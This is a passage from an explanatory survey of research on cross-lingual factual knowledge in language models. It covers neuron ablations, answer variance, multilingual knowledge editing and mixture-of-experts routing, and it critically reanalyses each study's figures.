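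Setting the Type-1 neurons to zero left the model almost unable to match sentences across languages. Normally, the model's internal state for a Japanese sentence is closer to its state for the English translation than to its state for an unrelated English sentence. With these neurons set to zero, this difference almost disappeared for Japanese and Korean, though some of it remained for Dutch and Italian. Setting random neurons from the same layers to zero had almost no effect.

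Tezuka and Inoue then tested whether the model could still answer factual questions. They took questions on which its answer had scored above 0.5 on F1, here a measure of how many words it shares with the correct answer:

| Language | Original F1 | Change without Type-1 neurons | Change without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
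| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |

Removing the neurons clearly harms the answers, but the pattern across languages is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. Dutch and Italian states are close to English ones from the first layers, so removing neurons that move states toward English should affect these languages least, yet their answers worsened most. Korean states lost nearly all their resemblance to the matching English states, but the answers hardly changed.

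One explanation is that the Dutch and Italian lists contain neurons that the model needs for any text. This is consistent with how little these neurons' responses differ between languages. Testing the model on English questions with the Italian neurons switched off would help to settle this. If this harmed its English answers as much as its Italian ones, "transfer" would be a misleading name for the neurons' function. The Korean result suggests that a model can answer a question even when its states no longer match the English ones, perhaps through a mechanism specific to Korean.

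### More random answers

All of these explanations assume a consistent fault inside the model. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that the model's most likely answer is usually the same in both languages, but that the model gives it a lower probability in the weaker one. A user who asks only once will therefore get a wrong answer more often in that language.

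Piratla and colleagues describe the model's preferences as a list of scores, which the model turns into probabilities by taking exponentials. Suppose the scores for Buddhism, Islam and Christianity are 3, 1 and 1 in English, which gives "Buddhism" a probability of 79%. If the scores in Spanish are half as large (1.5, 0.5 and 0.5), the ranking is the same but the probability falls to 58%. A majority vote over enough answers would choose "Buddhism" in both languages. They call this an unbiased error. With a biased error, Islam would have the highest score in Spanish, and voting would make the wrong answer more certain.

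Researchers tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on *ECLeKTic* and on exam questions that each mix languages. For each question, they sampled ten answers in the language where the fact originates and ten in each other language. Averaging more answers made the two sets more alike. They estimate that the error is unbiased for about 90% of the *ECLeKTic* questions and 95% of the exam questions.

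The growing resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. For *ECLeKTic*, they convert each answer into a vector and compare the average vectors. With n answers in each of two languages, the expected squared distance between the averages is

‖μₛ − μₜ‖² + (σₛ² + σₜ²) / n

where μₛ and μₜ are the true averages and σₛ² and σₜ² measure how much the answers vary. The second term shrinks as n grows, whether or not the true averages coincide, so biased answers would also seem to converge at first. The distance that remains after ten answers is more informative. Piratla and colleagues count an error as unbiased if this distance is no greater than one would expect between correct answers in different languages. But two different surnames or years may also have similar vectors, so this test could miss some biased errors.

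The 90% also refers to all questions, including those the model answers equally well in both languages, so it isn't the share of the accuracy gap that randomness explains. If a model's accuracy fell by ten points between languages, the whole fall could come from the remaining 10%.

One of their own examples is also hard to reconcile with their account. A Hindi source gives 1992 as the founding year of the organisation Kreeda Bharti. In other languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash gives varying years that average 1991.7, which looks unbiased. When they removed the randomness by setting the sampling temperature to zero, the answer was 1986 every time. Under their account, it should have been the most common answer, 1992. They suggest that the setting changes the reasoning before the answer, introducing a bias. That is possible, but an average close to 1992 doesn't show that 1992 was the most common answer.

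Showing the model the question in several languages at once produced the clearest practical gain. With five translations added, the share of *ECLeKTic* questions that GPT-5 answered correctly in both languages rose from 50.9% to 54.8%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 23.7% to 35.7%. None of the translations used the same script as the original, so the gain doesn't come from copying the source's spelling. But an extra translation might also help the model recognise a name, so the gain is compatible with the other explanations too.

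### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about simple changes to the question, at least if only one thing is wrong at a time:

| Main problem | Voting over repeated answers | Writing names as in the source language | Asking for the answer in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't recognise the name | Little help | Helps | Little help |
| It doesn't retrieve the relation | Little help | Little help | Little help |
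| It fails to convert the answer | Little help | Little help | Helps |
| Its answers vary randomly | Helps | Unclear | Little help |

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tests voting directly, with about 18,000 questions in 13 languages on facts that have Wikipedia coverage in each language tested. When the model reasoned once in the language of the question, it was right 62.1% of the time. Reasoning 13 times in that language and taking a majority vote gave 61.2%, and another way of choosing among the answers gave 64.0%. Reasoning once in each of 13 languages and taking a vote gave 72.3%.

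The contrast is larger in languages with other scripts. In Japanese, a single attempt scored 52.6%, a vote over Japanese attempts scored 53.3%, and a vote over attempts in 13 languages scored 72.1%. Repeating the question in Japanese should have helped much more if random variation were the main problem. For these facts, the most common answer in the question's language is often wrong.

At least one of the 13 attempts was right for 86.3% of the questions when each attempt used a different language, compared with 76.1% when they all used the question's language. Diskind and colleagues warn that such figures are optimistic, since more varied attempts are more likely to include a lucky guess. In some of their tests, the model selected which language to use after reasoning about where the fact came from. On *ECLeKTic*, this worked slightly better than giving it the true source language (53.1%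 against 51.0%), so reasoning about the origin may be useful in itself.

This result conflicts with the estimates by Piratla and colleagues, but one group measured whether answers in two languages come to agree, while the other measured whether they are correct. The groups also tested different facts. Voting might help more with a fact that the model knows from a single language and recalls with little confidence than with one for which it has a well-established wrong answer.

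Piratla and colleagues found that keeping a question in the target language but writing its names as in the source language removed 60% to 70% of the gap in Gemini 2.0 models. This suggests that much of the gap arises at the start of recall, when the model has to connect "Tailandia" with what it knows about Thailand. However, they also found questions that models answer in almost every language although the key name appears on the web in only three, so a model doesn't need to have seen a name in a language to recognise it there.

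The training experiments by Gaber and colleagues also suggest that the words themselves affect transfer. An extra training objective that pulled the hidden states for English and Arabic together left transfer at 2.5% of the effect of seeing a fact in the same language. Replacing Arabic words with English dictionary equivalents before training raised it to 12.6%. Similar states in the middle layers, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of a shared space, therefore don't guarantee that a fact learned in one language is available in another, and when it isn't, the model may have nothing to retrieve or convert.

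Applying the patching method of Fierro and colleagues to wrong answers could locate the failures. If a model answered a question about Thailand correctly in English but wrongly in Spanish, an experimenter could paste the English state at the country's name into the Spanish run and leave the rest of that run alone. If this corrected the answer, the model had failed to recognise the name. If it didn't, the experimenter could paste in the English state at the last token from a middle layer, where that state carries the relation but not yet the language. If this second patch corrected the answer, it would indicate weak recall. If neither patch worked and the right answer was present before the last layers, the failure would be in producing the Spanish word.

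Each intervention would need a control that pastes in a state from an unrelated English question. The experimenter would also have to ask each question many times to separate consistent errors from intermittent ones. Editing a fact in English and then asking about it in Spanish is another way to test whether the two languages recall facts through the same route. In mixture-of-experts models, the experimenter can also compare which expert blocks the model uses for right and wrong answers.

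## Editing a fact once for several languages

If a model uses the same stored fact in English and Spanish, an English edit that makes Cork the capital of Ireland should change the Spanish answer too. Several groups have therefore used editing to test whether languages share facts, but the test can indicate sharing where there is none or miss sharing that exists.

### Shared names and missed routes

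An edit made in one language can affect another because the subject's name is written the same way in both. ROME works at the last token of the subject. It records the activations of an MLP block's neurons there and changes the block's output weights so that the same activations produce a different result. When a sentence begins with "Steve Jobs", a model that processes text from left to right has processed only the name when it reaches "Jobs". Its activations at that token are therefore identical in English and Spanish, so the edit affects both, even if the model makes no other connection between the languages.

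An edit can also fail to spread between languages that share a stored fact. Different neurons might respond to "Ireland" and "Irlanda", then activate the same neurons to retrieve the capital. An edit that depends on the neurons for "Ireland" would not change the answer in Spanish. The model could also fail to convert the new answer into Spanish, as happened with "Ottawa" in Chinese.

A small experiment with BLOOM shows how hard such results are to interpret. In *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) used ROME to insert the English statement that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft into the 3-billion-parameter version. Microsoft's share of the model's combined score for "Apple" and "Microsoft" rose from 5% to 81% in English. It reached 88% in Spanish and 76% in Vietnamese, but only 19% in Hungarian and 9% in Greek. Five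 other facts followed the same pattern.

The names have the same tokens in all five languages. If the queries all begin with the name, the edit added the same vector to the state at "Jobs" every time, so something later in the network must have overridden it in Hungarian and Greek. BLOOM's developers did not include either language in its intended training text, so the model may process the rest of the sentence badly. The success in Spanish is also hard to interpret, because the shared name could explain it.

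### Answering consistently and sharing a fact

A model can give consistent answers in two languages even if it stores a separate copy of a fact for each, so Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, measure consistency and sharing separately. *Consistency* from one language to another is the share of facts known in the first that the model also gets right in the second. To measure *sharing*, they edit known facts in the first language to a false answer of the same kind, such as a different birthplace, and count how many of the successful edits also produce that false answer in the second. A model is unlikely to give that particular false answer without the edit.

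Their dataset, CLIKE, has about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and seven scripts, with three wordings for each relation. They tested four models with about 7 billion parameters: BLOOM, the Chinese-English model Qwen, and Llama 2 and Mistral, which they treat as English models. In each language they edited 500 facts that the model knew. They used ROME, ordinary fine-tuning, and MEMIT, an extension of ROME that changes many facts at once and spreads each change over several layers. The three methods gave similar patterns, with a correlation of 0.87.

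On average, 42.5% of the facts could be retrieved from a model in at least one language, but only 27.6% in its best language. The abstract gives the possible gain from sharing every fact across languages as 150%, but these figures imply 54%. The average edit took effect in only 1.5 to 2.0 languages, depending on the model, including the language of the edit.

These are some of the results for Mistral with MEMIT, in percent. The last column gives the success of the edit across different wordings in its own language:

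| From → to | Consistency | Edits that crossed | Edits that worked in the first language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish → English | 71 | 66 | 68 |
| English → Spanish | 48 | 41 | 57 |
| Russian → English | 70 | 31 | 51 |
| English → Russian | 18 | 15 | 57 |
| Hebrew → Arabic | 75 | 3 | 23 |
| Chinese → English | 44 | 2 | 38 |

An edit made in Spanish worked almost as well in English as in Spanish. By contrast, almost no edits made in Hebrew carried over to Arabic, even though Mistral gave the right Arabic answer for three quarters of the facts it knew in Hebrew. Ifergan and colleagues conclude that consistent answers across languages do not imply a shared representation, and that script is the main influence on sharing. BLOOM did best between languages with different scripts, but even its averages there were 36% for consistency and 8.4% for sharing.

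Names may explain part of the effect of script. Spanish and English usually spell a person's name the same way, as with "Steve Jobs", so an edit can transfer between them. Edits to birth and death years, which many languages write in the same digits, also transferred well, while edits to the names of authors and film directors did not. Edits made in Russian and tested in English are better evidence of sharing between languages, because names in the two scripts have hardly any tokens in common, yet these edits still worked in English about three fifths as often as in Russian.

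The low figures need as much care as the high ones. The figure for English to Russian is 15%, but Mistral could correctly answer in Russian only 18% of the facts it could answer in English. An edit can hardly replace an answer that the model could not give, so it would be fairer to count only facts it could answer in both languages. The Hebrew figure would still be low, but Hebrew edits often failed even when the question was just reworded in Hebrew. The model also had to write the new name exactly right in the second language. Counting how often the *old* answer disappears would test for sharing without requiring this.

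Further training in a second language raised the consistency of answers across languages more than it raised the sharing of stored facts between them. A version of Llama 2 with additional Chinese training answered correctly in Chinese for 22% of the facts it got right in English, but only 4% of the edits made in English carried over to Chinese.

### One update for English and Chinese

Zhang and colleagues look for neurons that are active in both languages and compute one update that works for both, rather than editing in one language and seeing whether the change spreads. They call their method LU-LAFNs, for "locating and updating language-agnostic factual neurons".

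To locate the neurons, the method runs the model on sentences in one language and counts the tokens on which each neuron's activation is above zero. It keeps each neuron whose count exceeds a fraction β of the highest count in that layer. For example, if the highest count is 1,000 and β = 0.9, it keeps neurons with counts above 900. It repeats this for each language and selects the neurons kept in all of them.

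In a preliminary analysis, Zhang and colleagues applied this rule to about 100,000 English sentences covering 34 relations and to their machine translations into Chinese. With β = 0.9 for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), the neurons selected in both languages were mostly in the middle layers and the last one. They say that these neurons represent the same factual knowledge in both languages. But a neuron that is active nearly as often as the most active one in its layer, on sentences about 34 different relations, is unlikely to hold any single fact.

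For an actual edit, they repeat the search on the fact itself, with 30 rewordings in each language. They then look for a set of values, ΔV, to add to the chosen neurons at the last token of the subject. An optimiser adjusts ΔV to reduce

L = L_target + 0.0625 × L_KL

The first term is small when the model assigns high probability to the new answer in every language. The second penalises changes to how the model continues a phrase such as "Ireland is a", to preserve its other knowledge about the subject. With the same ΔV, the model has to output "Cork" after an English question and the city's Chinese name after a Chinese one.

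The model's weights don't change. The program stores ΔV in a cache under the subject's names in all the languages, and when one of these names appears in a question, the program adds ΔV to the neurons' values. These are the exact-match scores for Llama 3.1 after editing in both languages. The comparison method is PMET, a refinement of MEMIT that Zhang and colleagues adapted to two languages. It had the best average of the methods they compared with their own.

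| Measure | English, LU-LAFNs | English, PMET | Chinese, LU-LAFNs | Chinese, PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 98.94 | 83.70 | 83.99 | 73.87 |
| Generality | 93.44 | 69.14 | 81.20 | 67.02 |
| Locality | 100.00 | 90.94 | 100.00 | 84.76 |
| Portability | 3.28 | 4.15 | 3.95 | 3.66 |
| Average | 73.92 | 61.98 | 67.29 | 57.33 |

The perfect locality comes from the cache. If a question doesn't contain the subject's name, the program doesn't apply the update, so the answer cannot change. Perfect locality accounts for about a fifth of the lead in English and nearly two fifths in Chinese. The locality test also leaves out the risky case, a different question about the same subject. After an edit to Ireland's capital, a question about Ireland's currency would trigger the update too. Portability measures whether the model can reason from the new fact, and neither method scores above about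 4%.

The method's lead in reliability and generality is real, but it is little evidence about the neurons. When editing Llama 3.1, Zhang and colleagues lowered β from 0.9 to 0.1, which selects 67.9% of the neurons in the edited layers. At that setting, the choice of neurons hardly affects the score. Averaged over both languages and two ways of scoring, the method reached 74.91 with the selected neurons, 74.85 with every neuron in those layers, and 74.69 with an equal number chosen at random. With β = 0.9, the value used in the analysis, it selected 1.6% of the neurons and scored 50.56, well below PMET's 67.40.

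The random comparison is also weak, since about two thirds of any random choice will be among the selected neurons. A comparison at β = 0.7, where editing 5% of the neurons was enough for a score of 70.25, would be more informative. If editing a random 5% did much worse, the selected neurons would at least be unusually good places to intervene. The experiment shows that editing these neurons can change a fact in two languages. It doesn't show that they stored the fact beforehand, because an optimiser that can adjust thousands of values and is given the desired answer in both languages may find a solution in almost any large group of neurons.

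In an early test on Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues examined sharing more directly by editing in one language only. After an English edit, the average score was 79.96 in English and 37.34 in Chinese. If locality was again perfect, the other three Chinese measures averaged about 16. The edit hardly carried over to Chinese, even though it was made through neurons selected for being active in both languages, and they then turned to editing the languages together.

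### How often an edit crosses in 2026

Test sets for multilingual editing are mostly translations from English, which may contain awkward wording and few facts that matter to speakers of the other language. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, started from Chinese instead. They had the language model DeepSeek-R1 draft facts on subjects such as Chinese literature and history, with English versions, and checked them by hand. They then edited about 1,000 of the 1,010 facts in Llama 3 with MEMIT. The table gives the percentage of the new answers' tokens that the model got right:

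| Language of the edit | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2 | 19.6 |
| English | 44.4 | 75.5 |
| Both | 63.2 | 72.7 |

The 44.4% on Chinese questions after English edits is probably only slightly above what the unedited model would score. Hu and colleagues give no scores for the unedited model, but PMET seems to have changed almost nothing. With PMET, Llama 3 scored about 42% to 43% on the Chinese questions and just under 20% on the English ones, whichever language they edited. These are probably the scores a model gets from partial matches alone. If so, almost none of the MEMIT edits crossed in either direction.

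Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes MEMIT made for Chinese and English edits. The two changes were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.03 to 0.04, and the change from editing both languages was close to their sum. They conclude that the model stores the languages' knowledge in separate subspaces. But the sum follows largely from MEMIT's formula, which adds up the contributions of the individual edits and then corrects for interference, so two batches of unrelated English edits should add up in much the same way.

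The edits in the two languages went through many of the same neurons but wrote different vectors into them. For 1,000 edits, the lists of neurons that changed most in each language had a Jaccard similarity of up to about 0.32. Hu and colleagues describe these lists as largely separate, but for lists of equal length, a similarity of 0.32 means that nearly half the entries are the same. If each list contains the top 5% of neurons, about 5% of the entries would match by chance.

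Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama 3.1 and the smaller Gemma 3 in English and tested them in four other languages. Their strongest method on Llama was AlphaEdit, a version of MEMIT that avoids directions already in heavy use by other knowledge. The second column below gives the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the new answer to the old one. The third is calculated from the average shift in the logarithm of their ratio:

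| Language | New answer preferred | Typical change in the ratio of new to old |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0% | × 2,600 |
| German | 89.6% | × 102 |
| Hindi | 58.7% | × 1.3 |
| Urdu | 54.1% | × 1.2 |
| Chinese | 57.9% | × 1.2 |

After the edit, the model preferred the new answer in more than half of Hindi cases, but the edit typically raised that answer's relative probability by only a third. In many of those cases, the model probably already preferred the new answer before the edit. German is the only one of the four languages that the edits clearly affected.

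Gemma seems to be an exception, since AlphaEdit's English edits produced large shifts in all five languages on the same test set, but the edits may have suppressed the old answers by damaging the model more generally. Edits made in Urdu shifted the English answers by 12.8 on the logarithmic scale and the Urdu answers by only 1.9. A fact that crossed from Urdu should not have a much larger effect in English than in Urdu.

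### What blocks an edit

ROME's formula allows Verma and colleagues to calculate how much of an English edit reaches another language. The edit changes the block's output weights by

ΔW = r₁ k₁ᵀC⁻¹ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

Here k₁ is the list of neuron activations at the English name, and r₁ is the vector that the edit is meant to add to the output. C records how strongly the neurons are active, alone and together, on ordinary text. If the activations at the Hindi name are k₂, the edit adds αr₁ instead of r₁, where

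α = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

Suppose two neurons vary independently. The first has a value of 10 at both the English and Hindi names, which is not unusual because its average squared value on ordinary text is 100. The second has a value of 1 at the English name and −1 at the Hindi name, with an average square of 1. The English values (10, 1) and the Hindi values (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. But dividing each neuron's contribution by its average square gives α = (1 − 1) / (1 + 1) = 0, so the edit has no effect in Hindi.

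The weighting discounts neurons that are active on everything, which many of the overlap counts for knowledge neurons didn't do. α is therefore a useful measure of how much two languages share the distinctive part of a name's activity. At layer 20 of Llama 3.1, α averaged 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu. Hindi and Urdu stayed below 0.08 in every layer. Even with these low values, the languages could still share a fact later in the model, because different neurons can add the same vector to the hidden state.

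A second obstacle is the direction of r₁. Verma and colleagues also made each edit directly in the other language and recorded the vector r₂ that it added. They split r₂ into a part along r₁ and a part at right angles to it, r₂⊥. If the first part is γr₁, the relative size of the remaining error is

‖r₂ − αr₁‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r₂⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

For German, γ is 0.47, α is 0.21 and the right-angled part is 0.91 times as long as r₁. The two terms are about 0.07 and 0.83, so even a perfect α would remove little of the error. The pattern was similar in the other languages. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact still left a right-angled part of 0.77 to 0.80. This test answers the objection by Hase and colleagues that the usual editing layer may be the wrong one.

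Verma and colleagues call this the dominant bottleneck, but r₂ is only one of many vectors that could produce the new answer, and r₁ might work in Hindi without resembling it. On 21 facts, they also compared r₁ with the vector for an English rewording of the same fact. The perpendicular part was 0.72 for the rewording, against 0.83 for German, 0.94 for Hindi and 1.03 for Chinese, so much of the mismatch arises without any change of language. The size of the error was also only weakly correlated (0.10 to 0.18) with whether an edit did worse than a direct edit in the other language.

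Their attempt to remove the first obstacle is more telling. They trained layers 16 to 25 of Llama 3.1 to give a subject similar activations in different languages, and then repeated the ROME edits:

| Language | α before | α after | New answer preferred, before | New answer preferred, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 | 0.86 | 72.6% | 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.62 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.52 | 46.7% | 59.2% |
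| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.58 | 33.6% | 39.5% |

More than half of each edit now reached every language, but success rose clearly only in Urdu and Chinese and fell in German. The orthogonal parts remained large, as expected if the directions were mismatched. However, the training also lowered the model's XNLI score by 4 to 8 points, so general damage could have hidden some of the benefit. Adding r₁ at full strength to the original model's state at the Hindi name would avoid that problem. If the model then gave the new answer, the direction would be good enough, and the failure would come from the Hindi name's activations. Verma and colleagues say that their findings don't rule out shared representations.

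The reliable way for a developer to correct a fact is still to supply it in every language. How much the edits interfere with each other varies. In *CLM-Bench*, using MEMIT to edit both English and Chinese lowered Llama 3's score by about 3 points in English and not at all in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues, using Llama 3.1 and a different test set, found that MEMIT's average score fell by 9.6 points in English and 5.6 in Chinese. When they edited 12 languages at once, PMET averaged 52.2 and their own cached update averaged 71.0.

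## Expert blocks that help answer a question in some languages

Most of the models discussed so far send every token through the same feed-forward blocks, so researchers have to work out from thousands of activations which parts mattered. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model instead has many smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Researchers can see which experts were picked, so if the model answers a question correctly in Spanish but not in Korean, they can check whether the router picked different ones.

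### How the router works

The router gives every expert a score based on the token's hidden state. Only the experts with the highest scores process the state, and the output of the layer is

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(h)

where h is the state, Eᵢ(h) is what expert i computes from it, and gᵢ is that expert's routing weight. The weights of the chosen experts add up to 1, and all the others are zero. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the router picks two. Under the most common rule, the first gets a weight of e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73 and the second gets 0.27, while the other two do nothing.

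Much of the multilingual work uses Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers of 128 experts, or 6,144 in total, and uses eight experts per layer for each token. GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model, has 5,760 experts in 45 layers. It also uses eight per layer for each token, plus one further expert in each layer that is always active. An expert is a much larger unit than a neuron. Each Qwen expert has about 4.7 million parameters and contains hundreds of neurons, so it probably contributes to many facts.

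### Routing by language

In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran translations of the same sentences through four models. They averaged the routing weights over each sentence and measured how far each language's averages were from the English ones. The difference was large in the first and last layers and much smaller in the middle. This U shape was clearest in Qwen. In OLMoE, a model trained on English, it appeared clearly only for languages the model has some ability in, such as French and Chinese.

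Routing in the middle layers seems to depend more on the subject and less on the language. When the researchers compared mathematical or medical texts with general ones, all in English, routing differed most in the middle layers. The router therefore doesn't use the same experts there for all text, which could otherwise have explained why two languages have similar averages. The models also tended to score higher on reading comprehension in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English, with correlations between routing distance and accuracy of −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE and −0.40 to −0.60 in GPT-OSS-20B.

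Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, switched off the experts in Qwen that respond mainly to one language. They call an expert "exclusive" to a language if that language accounts for over 40% of its use across ten languages, so an exclusive expert can still do most of its work in other languages. They tested five layers at a time on school mathematics problems:

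| Layers with exclusive experts off | Swahili accuracy | German accuracy | German answers in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| First five | 6.8% | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Five in the middle | 48.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% |
| Last five | 20.4% | 90.4% | 12.4% |

Switching off the early experts made the model misunderstand Swahili problems. When its late German experts were switched off, the model still solved the German problems but mostly stopped answering in German. The small effects of switching off experts in the middle layers are harder to interpret, because those layers have few exclusive experts.

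Counts of shared experts can mislead. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) classes 43.8% of the experts in Qwen's base version as shared between Hebrew and English, rising to 68.0% after further training on both languages. However, it groups experts by number and averages their language preferences across all layers. Experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated, so a Hebrew expert and an English expert can average out to a "shared" one. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) makes use of the separation between languages by training only the experts that a language relies on, which should hardly affect languages that rarely use them.

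### Finding the experts for one question

In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) looked for the experts behind individual facts in GLM and Qwen, rather than those behind whole languages or subjects. Their method, XICI, compares the languages in which the model answers a question correctly with those in which it fails. If the router uses an expert more in the languages with correct answers, that expert may have helped.

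They used 783 short questions from three datasets: 383 questions in 12 languages, 250 in 31 languages, and 150 about prehistory in 42 languages. One question is which species is usually associated with the first stone tools (the answer is *Homo habilis*). GLM answered 482 of the questions correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, and Qwen did so for 419. The models answered nearly all the rest wrongly in every language, so there were no correct answers to compare with the wrong ones.

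For each question and language, they averaged every expert's routing weight over all the tokens of the question and the answer. To exclude experts that probably do something more general, they dropped the first and last five expert layers of GLM and the first and last six of Qwen, where routing depends heavily on the language. They also dropped any expert that was among the top 1% by weight on more than 5% of a dataset's questions, which removed about 5% of all experts. Finally, they subtracted each expert's average weight in a language from its weight on each question in that language. If an expert has a weight of 0.030 on the stone-tool question in Spanish and averages 0.004 over all the Spanish questions, its excess is 0.026.

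The central step is a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to rank above those in another. Suppose the model answers a question correctly in three languages, where an expert's excesses are 0.026, 0.021 and 0.018, and incorrectly in three others, where they are 0.003, 0.001 and −0.002. The three highest excesses all come from the languages with correct answers. Only one of the 20 ways to split the six ranks evenly between the groups gives this result, so p = 0.05, which just meets the cut-off.

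With over 4,000 experts to test, up to about 200 could pass by chance, so the method also requires the median excess to be higher in the right languages, by at least 0.01 in GLM or 0.005 in Qwen. In the example, the medians are 0.021 and 0.001, so the expert passes under either threshold. If more than 25 experts qualify for a question, XICI keeps the 25 with the best combined ranking on the two criteria. It found experts for 381 questions in GLM, with an average of 20.4 per question, and for 325 in Qwen, with an average of 16.7.

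### Switching the experts off

To test these experts, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn lowered their scores so that the router picked others instead, and asked the question again in every language. For comparison, they switched off the experts found for a different question, and then an equal number of random experts:

| Experts switched off | GLM: right answers lost | GLM: wrong answers that became right | Qwen: right answers lost | Qwen: wrong answers that became right |
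|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found for this question | 48.0% | 3.9% | 35.5% | 3.4% |
| Found for another question | 7.3% | 3.8% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Random | 5.0% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

The contrast with random experts is far clearer than the contrast with random neurons in the MATRICE experiments. The comparison with another question's experts also rules out the explanation that the experts help with factual questions in general. The prehistory questions all concern one subject, so they also test whether the experts help with that subject as a whole. Intervening on experts found for another question made GLM lose only 8.0% of its right answers in that dataset, compared with 47.5% for the question's own experts, so most of the effect is specific to something narrower than prehistory.

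The researchers report that most of the experts identified for a question are unique to it, but chance alone could produce much of this, so it doesn't mean that each fact has its own experts. In the 12-language dataset, XICI chose about 22 experts for each of 134 questions in GLM, from roughly 4,200 candidates. If it had chosen them at random, about half would have appeared on only one list. Across the three datasets, it made about 7,800 selections from fewer than 4,500 experts, so many experts must appear on more than one list.

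Switching off all of a question's experts together made 69 of the 381 questions unanswerable in every language in GLM, and 38 of 325 in Qwen. These cases look like the best evidence for shared experts, but they may not be typical questions. GLM had been right in about ten languages per question on average, and a question it could answer in only two would be much easier to make unanswerable in every language. Some experts might also matter only in Spanish and Portuguese and others only in Japanese, in which case removing them all would make the question unanswerable in all three languages even if no expert was shared by all three. Switching experts off one at a time would help to show whether the same expert matters in every language.

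Averaging over the tokens of the answer also causes a problem. The text contains some form of "Homo habilis" only when the model is right. An expert that helps to write that name would have a higher weight in the languages where the model answers correctly, and switching it off could spoil the answer even if it played no part in recalling the fact. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn include the answer because they don't want to assume when recall happens, and they accept that an expert may support some step in retrieval without storing the fact. Repeating the search with only the question's tokens would show how many of the experts are found only when the answer's tokens are included.

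### Translations compared with English paraphrases

The method doesn't strictly need several languages, since a model can also answer one wording correctly and another wrongly. For the 250 questions that had 31 translations, the researchers made ten English paraphrases with Gemini 3 Pro, and repeated the search with the original and the paraphrases:

| | GLM, 11 English wordings | GLM, 31 languages | Qwen, 11 English wordings | Qwen, 31 languages |
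|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with mixed results | 76 | 158 | 125 | 139 |
| Questions with experts found | 47 | 125 | 56 | 102 |
| Average experts per question | 9.7 | 15.2 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Right answers lost | 34.5% | 50.1% | 18.2% | 34.5% |

Translations worked better than English wordings, but there were nearly three times as many of them, and more examples make the statistical test more reliable. The dataset with 12 languages is closer in number to the 11 English wordings. On that dataset, switching off the experts made GLM lose 43.7% of its right answers and Qwen 33.2%, still well above the results for the English wordings. But the questions were different, and the method found about twice as many experts for each question, so the advantage may not come from using several languages.

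If rewording an English question can change which experts the router uses and whether the answer is right, then some of the differences between languages may come from wording, since translating a question changes both its language and its wording. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing several paraphrases of each question in each of several languages.

### Which experts the method can find

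XICI selects mixed units by design. Subtracting each language's average removes the part of an expert's use that is due to the language. The part due to the question is the same in every language, so it cancels when the test compares languages in which the model answers correctly with those in which it doesn't. This leaves the part due to the combination of question and language. If the router uses an expert equally for the stone-tool question in all 42 languages, that expert won't pass the test, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

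Experts at the other extreme are also likely to drop out. To raise the median, an expert needs a high excess in about half of the languages with right answers, so an expert that helps only in Spanish will normally fail if the model is also right in nine other languages. A fact known in only one language could in principle reveal a language-bound expert. But in the 12-language dataset, the lowest possible p for such a fact is 1/12, or 0.083, so no expert can pass. (With 31 or 42 languages, one could.)

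Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn start from the view that models store most knowledge independently of language and that inconsistency arises because models fail to access it in some languages. Their results fit this view, but their method filters out most language-bound experts, so it can't measure how common those experts are. It does find experts that the router uses in several languages where the model succeeds and uses less in languages where it fails. The table of earthquake and joy neurons had no row for such a unit because identifying one requires comparing at least three languages.

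Splitting the existing data could test sharing more directly. For a question that GLM answers correctly in ten languages, the researchers could choose the experts using five of the languages and switch those experts off in the other five. If losses were as frequent there as in the first five, the experts would matter beyond the languages used to select them. If losses were mainly in the first five, much of the 48.0% would come from experts tied to particular languages.

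### Answers that survive

About half of GLM's right answers and nearly two thirds of Qwen's stayed right without the usual experts. The researchers attribute this to redundant routes to a fact, which let other experts take over. This resembles the pairs of degenerate neurons in mBERT and mGPT, where either neuron was enough on its own.

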